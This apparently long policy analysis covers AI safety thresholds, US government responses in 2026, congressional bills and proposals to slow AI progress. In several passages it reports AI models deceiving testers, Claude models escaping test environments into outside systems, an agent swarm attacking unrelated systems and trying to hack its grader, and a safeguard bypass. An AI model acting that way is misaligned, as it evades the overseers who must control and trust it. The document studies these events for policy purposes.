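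The laws that have passed partly support both Habryka and Karnofsky. Their conditions are mostly compute thresholds, as Habryka would expect, because legislators can write a number of operations into a law more easily than the result of a biology test. Above those thresholds, the laws often require a document modelled on the RSP, as Karnofsky hoped. The EU's code comes closest to a full if-then rule, since companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But the companies set their own criteria for that judgement, so the code has the same weakness as their policies.

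Nobody can say what the same people would have achieved by campaigning for direct limits. Habryka's figures are rough. He first suggested that most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 had revolved around the RSP, then lowered this to roughly 15–20% of its work when Karnofsky objected. Some of the effort he counts as diverted would have gone into testing for dangerous capabilities anyway, because such testing predates if-then commitments and is useful without them.

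Habryka is more convincing than Karnofsky about what Anthropic had promised. He says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, so that it could not give in to temptation later. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression. He points out that he had always written about exceptions, and argues that rigid promises can commit a company to the wrong action when circumstances change. That may be so, but a company that can remove a promise when it becomes too burdensome has not bound itself. People who relied on the promise, some of them when choosing where to work, were entitled to know that Anthropic could remove it.

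### Conditions that people would once have named

Supporters of "retroactive" if-then commitments argue that companies should act as if they had agreed in 2020 to stop and work out what safeguards they needed when certain warning signs appeared. Those signs might have included an AI that deceives people or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done both in tests, so companies should, they say, pause until safety researchers agree on what to do.

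The argument is useful when people's sense of what is normal shifts. Americans on Twitter stopped remarking on unusual temperatures within a few years, and people may get used to strange behaviour by AI even faster. A result that would have alarmed almost everyone in 2020 can seem routine if last year's model did something similar. People can notice this shift by asking what they would have said about the result beforehand.

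But the conditions are easy to choose in hindsight. People in 2020 might also have named signs that turned out to be harmless. For instance, many AI researchers expected machines to need decades to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest, and might have treated success as a sign that machines could do almost anything. A model that deceives its testers in an artificial setting is a reason for concern, but it may not be able to do much damage. The proposal also doesn't make clear when the pause would end, since safety researchers may never agree.

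A fairer version would use only conditions written down at the time, and Anthropic's old policy provides one. Its highest research threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, defined as two years of progress in one. Staff understood this to mean that, on reaching the threshold, the company would have to make its model weights impossible for government hackers to steal, or pause. Less than nine months after dropping that requirement, Anthropic declared that it had met a closely related threshold. It had changed the definition in the meantime and based the declaration partly on models that did not yet exist, so the old policy might not have forced it to stop. But under that policy, Anthropic would at least have had to explain publicly why it was continuing.

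### Measurement, competition and speed

The uncertainty over Opus 4 was mainly a failure of measurement. The quick tests were too easy, and the laboratory work was too difficult for most novices with or without AI. Better tests could have reduced the uncertainty whether or not the company had competitors, but they would not have settled whether 1.97 counts as two. A threshold that depends on such precision needs a range in which the company starts to act before it is sure.

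Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of competition. The company said that if it paused, it would fall behind less careful developers and lose its influence over safety. Competition also creates most of the pressure not to declare that a model has reached a threshold, although a company without competitors would still lose revenue by stopping. More accurate tests would not have removed that pressure, and might have increased it by making a crossed threshold harder to deny. A law that binds every developer could remove it, at least within one country.

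Exponential growth made both problems worse, and it caused some failures by itself. If models had stopped improving in May 2025, the laboratory studies would have produced evidence about the models people were using, and Anthropic would have had time to define ASL-4. Anthropic had put this off because the models that would need it seemed several generations away, but when the doubling time is short, several generations can pass before a company finishes planning.

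If security against government attackers takes three years to build and capabilities double every 3.6 months, capabilities will double ten times before it is ready. The trigger for starting work would therefore have to be set at about one thousandth of the dangerous level, where a test would have found almost nothing to worry about. The safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 took less than two years to prepare and did not need help from a government, which is a large part of why the threshold for those safeguards worked.

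## Government responses to AI capabilities and incidents

Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments to act. In June 2026 the US government forced two of the company's models off the market three days after their release, though no published threshold required it to. That year is therefore an imperfect test of whether governments respond to a trend, to a trigger set in advance or to events.

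### From Mythos to the Accord

| Date in 2026 | Action | Prompt | Delay | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | The model's hacking ability | None, since it acted before general release | None (company's choice) |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Mythos Preview | About two months | Binds agencies, voluntary for companies |
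| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Three days after release | Binding export control |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners | A government request | None, since it acted before general release | Formally voluntary |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls, and the models return on 1 July | Talks with Anthropic | 18 days after imposing them | Ends the licence requirement |
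| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | AI models getting into outside systems | Nearly eight weeks after three companies had reported incidents | None |

The June order gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities and a voluntary channel for developers to share models before release, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It did not define the "covered frontier models" this would apply to. Trump had withdrawn an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese rivals. According to another law firm, Arnold & Porter (2026), that draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and the final order cut this to 30. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration was still reluctant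 to regulate the industry.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. The directive arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees too (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic cut off access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*).

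According to an Anthropic statement published by MLex (2026), officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Those safeguards kept the public from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, the model on which Fable 5 is built. Anthropic replied that the method worked in only one specific instance, and that it could draw similar abilities out of other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 became available again worldwide, but Mythos 5 was at first available only to US organisations.

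By then the government had also influenced a second company, OpenAI, which had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 but began with a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Over the summer, AI companies disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems. One incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without permission, and Meta also reported a testing incident.

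The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September. It calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

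The Accord isn't a policy trigger, because its controls are supposed to apply all the time rather than start when some measure reaches a set level. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force added a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. That is three months after the signing, which is quick, though the Accord itself creates no legal duty to comply.

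### What the government was responding to

Events explain the timing of these responses far better than the trend in AI capabilities does. Measurements of AI progress had been public for years, but the order followed Mythos Preview, the export controls followed a report of a bypass, and the Accord followed a run of incidents. Representative Don Beyer also cites "recent AI incidents" as a reason for urgency in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. All of these were focusing events as Birkland described them, and lawmakers already had proposals ready.

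Governments that wait for accidents usually act late on a hazard that grows exponentially, but the US government was lucky. Mythos Preview was above trend at exploiting software flaws, and it alarmed officials before anyone had used it for a catastrophic attack. Several of the summer's incidents happened during testing. If capabilities had stayed on trend, the first scare might have come later and been more serious.

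The federal trigger that Trump revoked in January 2025 would have given the government earlier notice of Mythos Preview. The model probably exceeded the trigger's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so officials would have heard about the training and then received the test results automatically. They could not have stopped the release, but they would have had a reason to recruit people who could understand the results.

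Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, thinks the government lacked this preparation. PYMNTS quotes him as saying that because officials had been dismissive of the risks, there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". Khan is not a neutral source, since he served the administration whose order Trump revoked. But if he is right, dropping the trigger meant the government needed more time to act once it wanted to.

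The year's events can't show how governments behave in general, because they come from one country, whose government was already in a dispute with one of the companies. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a Pentagon contract. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, wrote that he could not tell whether the June directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about capabilities as well as about Anthropic, although it was not an order like the June directive.

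### Fast action without a published rule

The directive shows that a government can act within days if it has a law it can use. Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had used such letters fairly often for chip exports to China, but never this broadly.

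British ministers had similarly used a 1984 public health act to impose the lockdown in March 2020. In both cases, the government used an old law to avoid waiting for a new one, but the old law also determined what it could do. Export law concerns foreigners, so the Commerce Department responded to a flaw in a model's safeguards with a rule about its users' nationality.

The government acted within days of the release of Fable 5, but its response looks slower when counted from the first sign of the danger. A Claude model with exceptional hacking abilities existed by April at the latest, and it took another two months, about half the current doubling time, to issue an executive order that bound no company. When officials acted on Fable 5, it was already available to hundreds of millions of people. A rule requiring a test of the safeguards before release might have caught the flaw before anyone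 outside could exploit it.

The government finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September, a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A month later, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare, 2026). Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, meaning that in practice companies need approval that no statute requires. The June order had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, and Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created it without statutory authority.

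Conner goes further in the Center for American Progress article, warning that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a company's product while letting a competitor's through. Both cases are hypothetical, and the Center is a critic of the administration. Conner nevertheless accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

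Secrecy also affects safety, because companies can't prepare for a standard they have never seen. Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards were ready on time in 2025 because the company knew the threshold in advance and worked towards it. If the Commerce Department had said publicly what kind of bypass it would not tolerate, Anthropic and OpenAI could have looked for one before launch. Anthropic complained that applying the June standard to everybody "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The government gave no detailed reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether that is true or whether the directive was a false alarm.

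Tech Policy Press suggests publishing the threshold that triggers a review while keeping the tests themselves classified. Export rules for hardware already work this way, with public limits on processor speed. Those limits needed constant revision when computers improved quickly, and a public capability threshold probably would too. Officials who decide case by case can adapt immediately, which helps when the growth rate is uncertain. In June 2026 the government could act fast without a trigger, but it needed one to give companies notice and to show that it was treating them alike.

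### Waiting until the risks are definite

After the directive, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a clear and fair process set by statute. The company had not pressed for such a statute in 2023 or 2024, and Amodei explained why in an essay that June.

He wrote that Anthropic already expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape its developers' control. But it did not know what form these risks would take, how to test for them or what would reduce them. A law written at that point might have created pointless work and missed the main dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, where he estimated that requirements that hardly matter could easily end up taking 95% of the compliance effort. A law is also much harder to correct than a company's own policy. For the same reasons, he had mixed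 feelings about California's SB 1047.

In his view, most policymakers would not have listened anyway, because AI at the time looked like an ordinary consumer product. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. If the risks became definite, legislators could use this evidence to write well-targeted rules.

Amodei thinks that moment came with Mythos Preview. He now wants AI regulated like aircraft, with outside testers examining every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He welcomed the June order but worried that early government actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

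His reasoning is a version of Collingridge's dilemma, which he mentions, and the uncertainty he describes was real. But Congress can take years to act. Lawmakers who start writing binding rules only when the danger is plain have set their trigger at roughly the harmful level, whereas the placement formula puts the trigger at about 1% of that level for a two-year lead time. Disclosure laws were supposed to make the second step faster. California's law had been in force for only about three months when Anthropic itself announced Mythos Preview, so there is little sign that disclosure laws produced the evidence that changed his mind.

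Congress also had an option between detailed rules and no rules. In 2024 it could have created a testing agency and a narrow emergency power, and let the agency choose the tests later. Congress would have needed to know much less about which risks would arrive first, and the agency would have had two years to hire staff.

Some critics, including Habryka, had wanted much stronger laws much sooner. This June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft federal bill that would have overridden state laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

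Sacks makes nearly the opposite complaint, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes rules to suit itself, for instance by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. The dispute over who should fall under a 10²⁵ threshold is partly about this. The June directive fits his theory poorly, because Anthropic's warnings seem to have helped persuade the government to remove Anthropic's own products. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, remarked that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. But the warnings could still have been part of a strategy that backfired, so the law Anthropic proposed is a better test of the accusation.

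### Anthropic's draft bill

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that under the central test in the draft Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The test omits automated research, the fourth risk in Amodei's essay, perhaps because it would do harm only through the other three.

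Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers and their models. If they found such a risk, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

The 72-hour limit matters much less than the interval between evaluations. AI time horizons grow by about 2% in 72 hours. According to Rijo, evaluations would be 180 days apart, long enough for time horizons to roughly triple at the current rate.

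"Imminent" may be the most important word in the test. Like the urgency test that worried British officials in March 2020, this test may be met only when little time remains. A late trigger may sometimes be good enough here, because blocking a release can take effect in hours. But blocking a release would fail if the model had already leaked or if the harm came from the company's internal use. The test also sets the size of the harm but doesn't make clear how probable it must be. Two evaluators could agree that a model might help cause 5,000 deaths and still disagree about whether a 1% chance of this meets the test.

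A trigger of this kind also limits the government, because the word "only" means that officials could not block a model below the stated level, however worried they were. The bypass that Anthropic described in June worked in one specific instance and very likely would not have met the test. Hashim says the draft reads as if Anthropic's business interests had won. In his view, it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and passing it could prevent stronger regulation later.

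Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic said it would revise the text. Anthropic had just lost two products for 18 days without a detailed explanation, so it had reason to want a limit, as any company in its position would. This supports a mild version of Sacks's accusation, but the limit would also have protected Anthropic's competitors from an arbitrary order.

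### Three bills in Congress

Congress moved more slowly than the executive branch. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December, members had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the version of Anthropic's draft that Politico obtained.

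| Proposal | Measure | Level | Action | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Tests by independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard | Government may block a dangerous model | Time to set up the regulator and testing system |
| MONITOR Act | Tests by independent organisations | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | No release without approval | Same, then a wait for each approval |
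| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Tests by government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards the government would set | Commerce Secretary may block the model | 18 months for most measures, almost none for emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft | Assessments by registered evaluators | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Government may block release or use | 180 days between evaluations, then up to 72 hours to report |

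The three bills leave the level to a regulator, which can revise it more easily than Congress could revise a number in a statute. This addresses much of Amodei's worry about writing rules too early, but it also means nobody can yet say how strict any of the bills would be.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a slow or inconclusive evaluation would delay the company instead of exposing the public to risk. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, and a statute could add the published criteria that the current system lacks. However, false alarms or a short-staffed regulator would hold up useful models. Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

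Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, from Beyer, Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, the strongest bill. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which matters if the danger comes from AI speeding up the company's own research. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people, such as breaking into their systems, and this liability would not depend on a threshold. The bill would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

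The Act's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. By the placement formula, Congress would have to pass it when capabilities were at 1/32 of the level at which its protections must be working, assuming the faster growth rate, or at about 1/6 with the older seven-month doubling time. If Congress took another year to pass the bill, the measures would start 30 months from today. At the faster rate, the right time to begin would have been when capabilities were at about 1/300 of that level.

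If Congress passed the Act now, its main rules would take effect in mid-2028. The best public models currently have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on software tasks. By mid-2028 it would be about 160 hours (four weeks of full-time work) at the slower growth rate, or about 860 hours (five months) at the faster one. The rules would be in time only for dangers that begin above those levels. Nobody knows where those dangers begin, and a time horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to the risk of biological weapons. But the bill's sponsors cite incidents that have already happened, so the bill is unlikely to be aimed only at models that can do five months of work.

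Necessary work, such as writing standards and recruiting evaluators, would take up some of the 18 months. Congress could shorten the lead time by making the simplest duties take effect early, including incident reports and access for evaluators, and by funding recruitment before the rest of the law took effect.

Until the standards were ready, the government could issue emergency orders. Jacobs describes these as a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and the sponsors promise due process. For its first year and a half, then, the Act would mostly let officials stop a model within days on their own judgement, as they did in June 2026, but under a law Congress had written for the purpose.

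## Proposals to limit the rate of AI progress

Thresholds based on compute or capability don't limit the speed of AI progress. They trigger requirements when models reach a certain level, so faster growth leaves everyone less time to prepare. A rate limit would slow the growth itself. The SAFE AI Act would let the US government set one, and in the second half of 2026 company employees, chief executives, researchers and California legislators proposed several others. There is almost no record of how such limits work in practice.

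### What a longer doubling time gains

Suppose AI is five doublings below the level at which it becomes dangerous. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, it will reach that level in 18 months. If a rate limit stretched the doubling time to seven months, it would take 35 months, or 17 months longer. The limit adds 3.4 months per doubling, so one that starts when only two doublings remain would add about seven months.

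A rate limit can also make a trigger set for slower growth useful again, because slowing AI progress to the earlier rate restores the lost time to respond. The limit applies at every level, so nobody has to know exactly which level is dangerous.

A limit on the rate of AI progress delays useful models along with dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slower progress but also recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

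### From the employees' letter to a waiting period

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The think tank IFP later counted over 1,300 signatories. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter's request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. The letter did not ask for a particular speed.

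Commentators disagreed about what "pace" meant. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in his September essay. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. If the doubling time were seven months instead of 3.6, the growth he expected in those six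 to 12 months would take about 12 to 23 months.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian countries too. The evaluators matter most for a rate limit, because without them nobody outside a company could tell whether it had slowed down.

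*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and broader powers to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

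Making researchers wait to use new models slows progress more when AI is improving faster. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and researchers are kept 60 days behind, the best model they can use has about 68% of the newest model's time horizon. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same wait would leave them with about a quarter of it. This fits Amodei's description of the wait as a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. Adjusting to the pace of progress gives the wait a considerable advantage over a static threshold, which fast growth makes obsolete.

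### How much time would a wait buy?

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve future models' capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of both waits with a computer model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's computer model to estimate how much a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence.

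The table gives their results alongside the simple calculation above. Lifland's figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the others are for 60 days.

| Wait | Horizon of the best usable model, compared with the newest | Delay until AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
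|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days or more | 68% | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The delay can be longer than the wait because each generation of models arrives later and so starts helping to develop the next one later. But research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would not gain that much time. Over five doublings, gaining one year requires a doubling time of six months, and gaining two years requires 8.4 months. A doubling time of about 4.4 months gains only 126 days. Amodei did allow for an agency to extend the wait, and he also proposed other measures.

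Both estimates come from the same group's model, so their agreement is not an independent check, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. He also made what he calls a generous assumption, that the 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. If the rule covered only "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

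Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment training. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the start moved from November to January.

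Lifland estimates that delaying Anthropic's training run by six weeks will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect. The company's other research continues during the delay, so the run can start with better methods. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to protect the weights, which would reduce the danger without changing when those capabilities arrive.

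Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. These measures are all voluntary, and the company dropped its earlier promise to pause once keeping it became too burdensome. The 14-day wait is too new for anyone to know whether staff will find it workable or whether the evaluators could detect a breach.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

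This proposal amounts to a series of capability thresholds. It would slow progress only if safety work were slower than capabilities research, so that companies had to wait at each threshold. The speed of progress would then depend on the speed of safety work, which is an appealing rule if somebody can judge honestly when the safeguards are good enough.

The suggested measure comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the fragment that actually came next. Its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that assigned every correct fragment a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero and a perplexity of one.

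Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that progress in prediction is therefore the key to understanding progress in AI. Perplexity also can't run out as a measure the way METR's tasks do, because models can always predict text a little better.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%. Because the loss fell by only 0.23 between those two points, companies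 would have to measure it to at least two decimal places for a limit based on it to mean much.

Pachocki proposed that companies not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Altman and Brockman's essay did not name an outside body to check this.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models. He pointed out that each company tests its models on its own code, so the numbers are not comparable. One company's code may be more repetitive than another's, which would make it easier to predict. A shared test would solve this, but it would have to stay secret, because a model that had seen the text in training would predict it too well.

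Kaplan's stronger objection is that perplexity misses what happens after pretraining. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, a difference that arose after pretraining. Kaplan expects that if companies capped only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained to earn high scores may learn to cheat the grader, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to do.

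This makes perplexity unsuitable as the only measure, but it could still be one of several. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, although no limit had been agreed, and that the pause hurt the company competitively.

### Publishing how companies divide their compute

Another approach is to limit the resources used to make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their computing power, so that a regulator or an agreement between companies could limit the share used for capabilities research.

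A company would log every job its chips run, recording who started it, what type of chip it used and how long it took. It would convert usage of different chips into a common unit, then use both AI and human judgement to sort the jobs into categories. Any research that makes models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, its methods and its estimated error rate, and an outside auditor would check them.

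In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that is not slowing down spends 66% of its compute on capabilities and about a fifth on serving customers. With pacing, the share for capabilities falls to 20% and the share for customers rises to 51%. The chips stay in use, so the company can keep earning money from them, which makes the proposal easier to accept than a rule that would leave data centres idle.

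The company would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities work, with bigger projects more likely to be picked. If the company had mislabelled 5% of the compute used by these projects, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project 79% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise it from the description. Dean and Larsen accept that the boundary between capabilities work and other work is hard to define. They suggest putting the disclosures into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later into financial reports, where false statements have more serious consequences.

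Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces the compute for capabilities research by a factor of 3.3, but only once. If the company's total compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate Kumar and Manning expected for the whole world, capabilities research would be using as much compute as before the cut after about ten months. To hold that compute at the reduced level, a regulator would have to cut the permitted share by about 30% every quarter, from 20% to 14% and then to 10%. A fixed cap on the share therefore has some of the same problems as a static threshold.

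### California's bill

A California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would let officials make such adjustments. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, the first day of the legislative session, although the announcement on his website, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, is dated 4 December. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor.

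Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require the leading developers to report every month how much compute they use for safety and for capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the share of compute that companies may use for recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories "moving fastest", but did not name them.

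A day later, the same outlet described the limits differently. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) said the office could restrict research or delay a model's internal use only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. A cap that always applies would slow progress from the day it took effect, whereas limits that depend on a finding would work like a policy trigger and would take time because people would have to collect the evidence and argue about it.

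Under either version, an office that can change the numbers itself has an advantage over the legislature, which must pass an amendment to move the compute threshold in SB 53. But a quarter is already more than 80% of the current doubling time. The office normally prepares for emergencies such as fires and earthquakes, so it would also need people who understand AI research.

The bill also has to pass first. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that in November Governor Newsom recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, and that his successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly after taking office in January. If the bill followed SB 53's calendar, it would apply from January 2028, and capabilities would have grown about twelvefold by then at the current rate. Legislators could avoid most of that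 delay by passing it as an urgency measure, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds majority.

Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the wider package of bills, which would also require emergency plans for shutting down unsafe AI.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

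David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). But rate limits are poorly suited to keeping small competitors out, since they bind the leading companies first and give everyone else time to catch up. A company looking for protection would also normally ask for less liability and for a federal law that overrides stronger state laws. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and he opposes using a federal law to override most stronger state laws, as Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

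The objection is stronger if the leading companies all slow down together, because they could then spend less on outpacing each other and use more of their chips for paying customers, as in Dean and Larsen's example. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Regulators should therefore set and check the limits themselves, and should not assume that a limit is harmless to competition just because the companies support it.

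The AI Daily Brief reports another complaint about the employees' letter, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. But a company that slows down alone loses ground. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a good argument for a rule that binds all of them, though it doesn't excuse a company from taking precautions until there is one.

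### Slowing down or stopping

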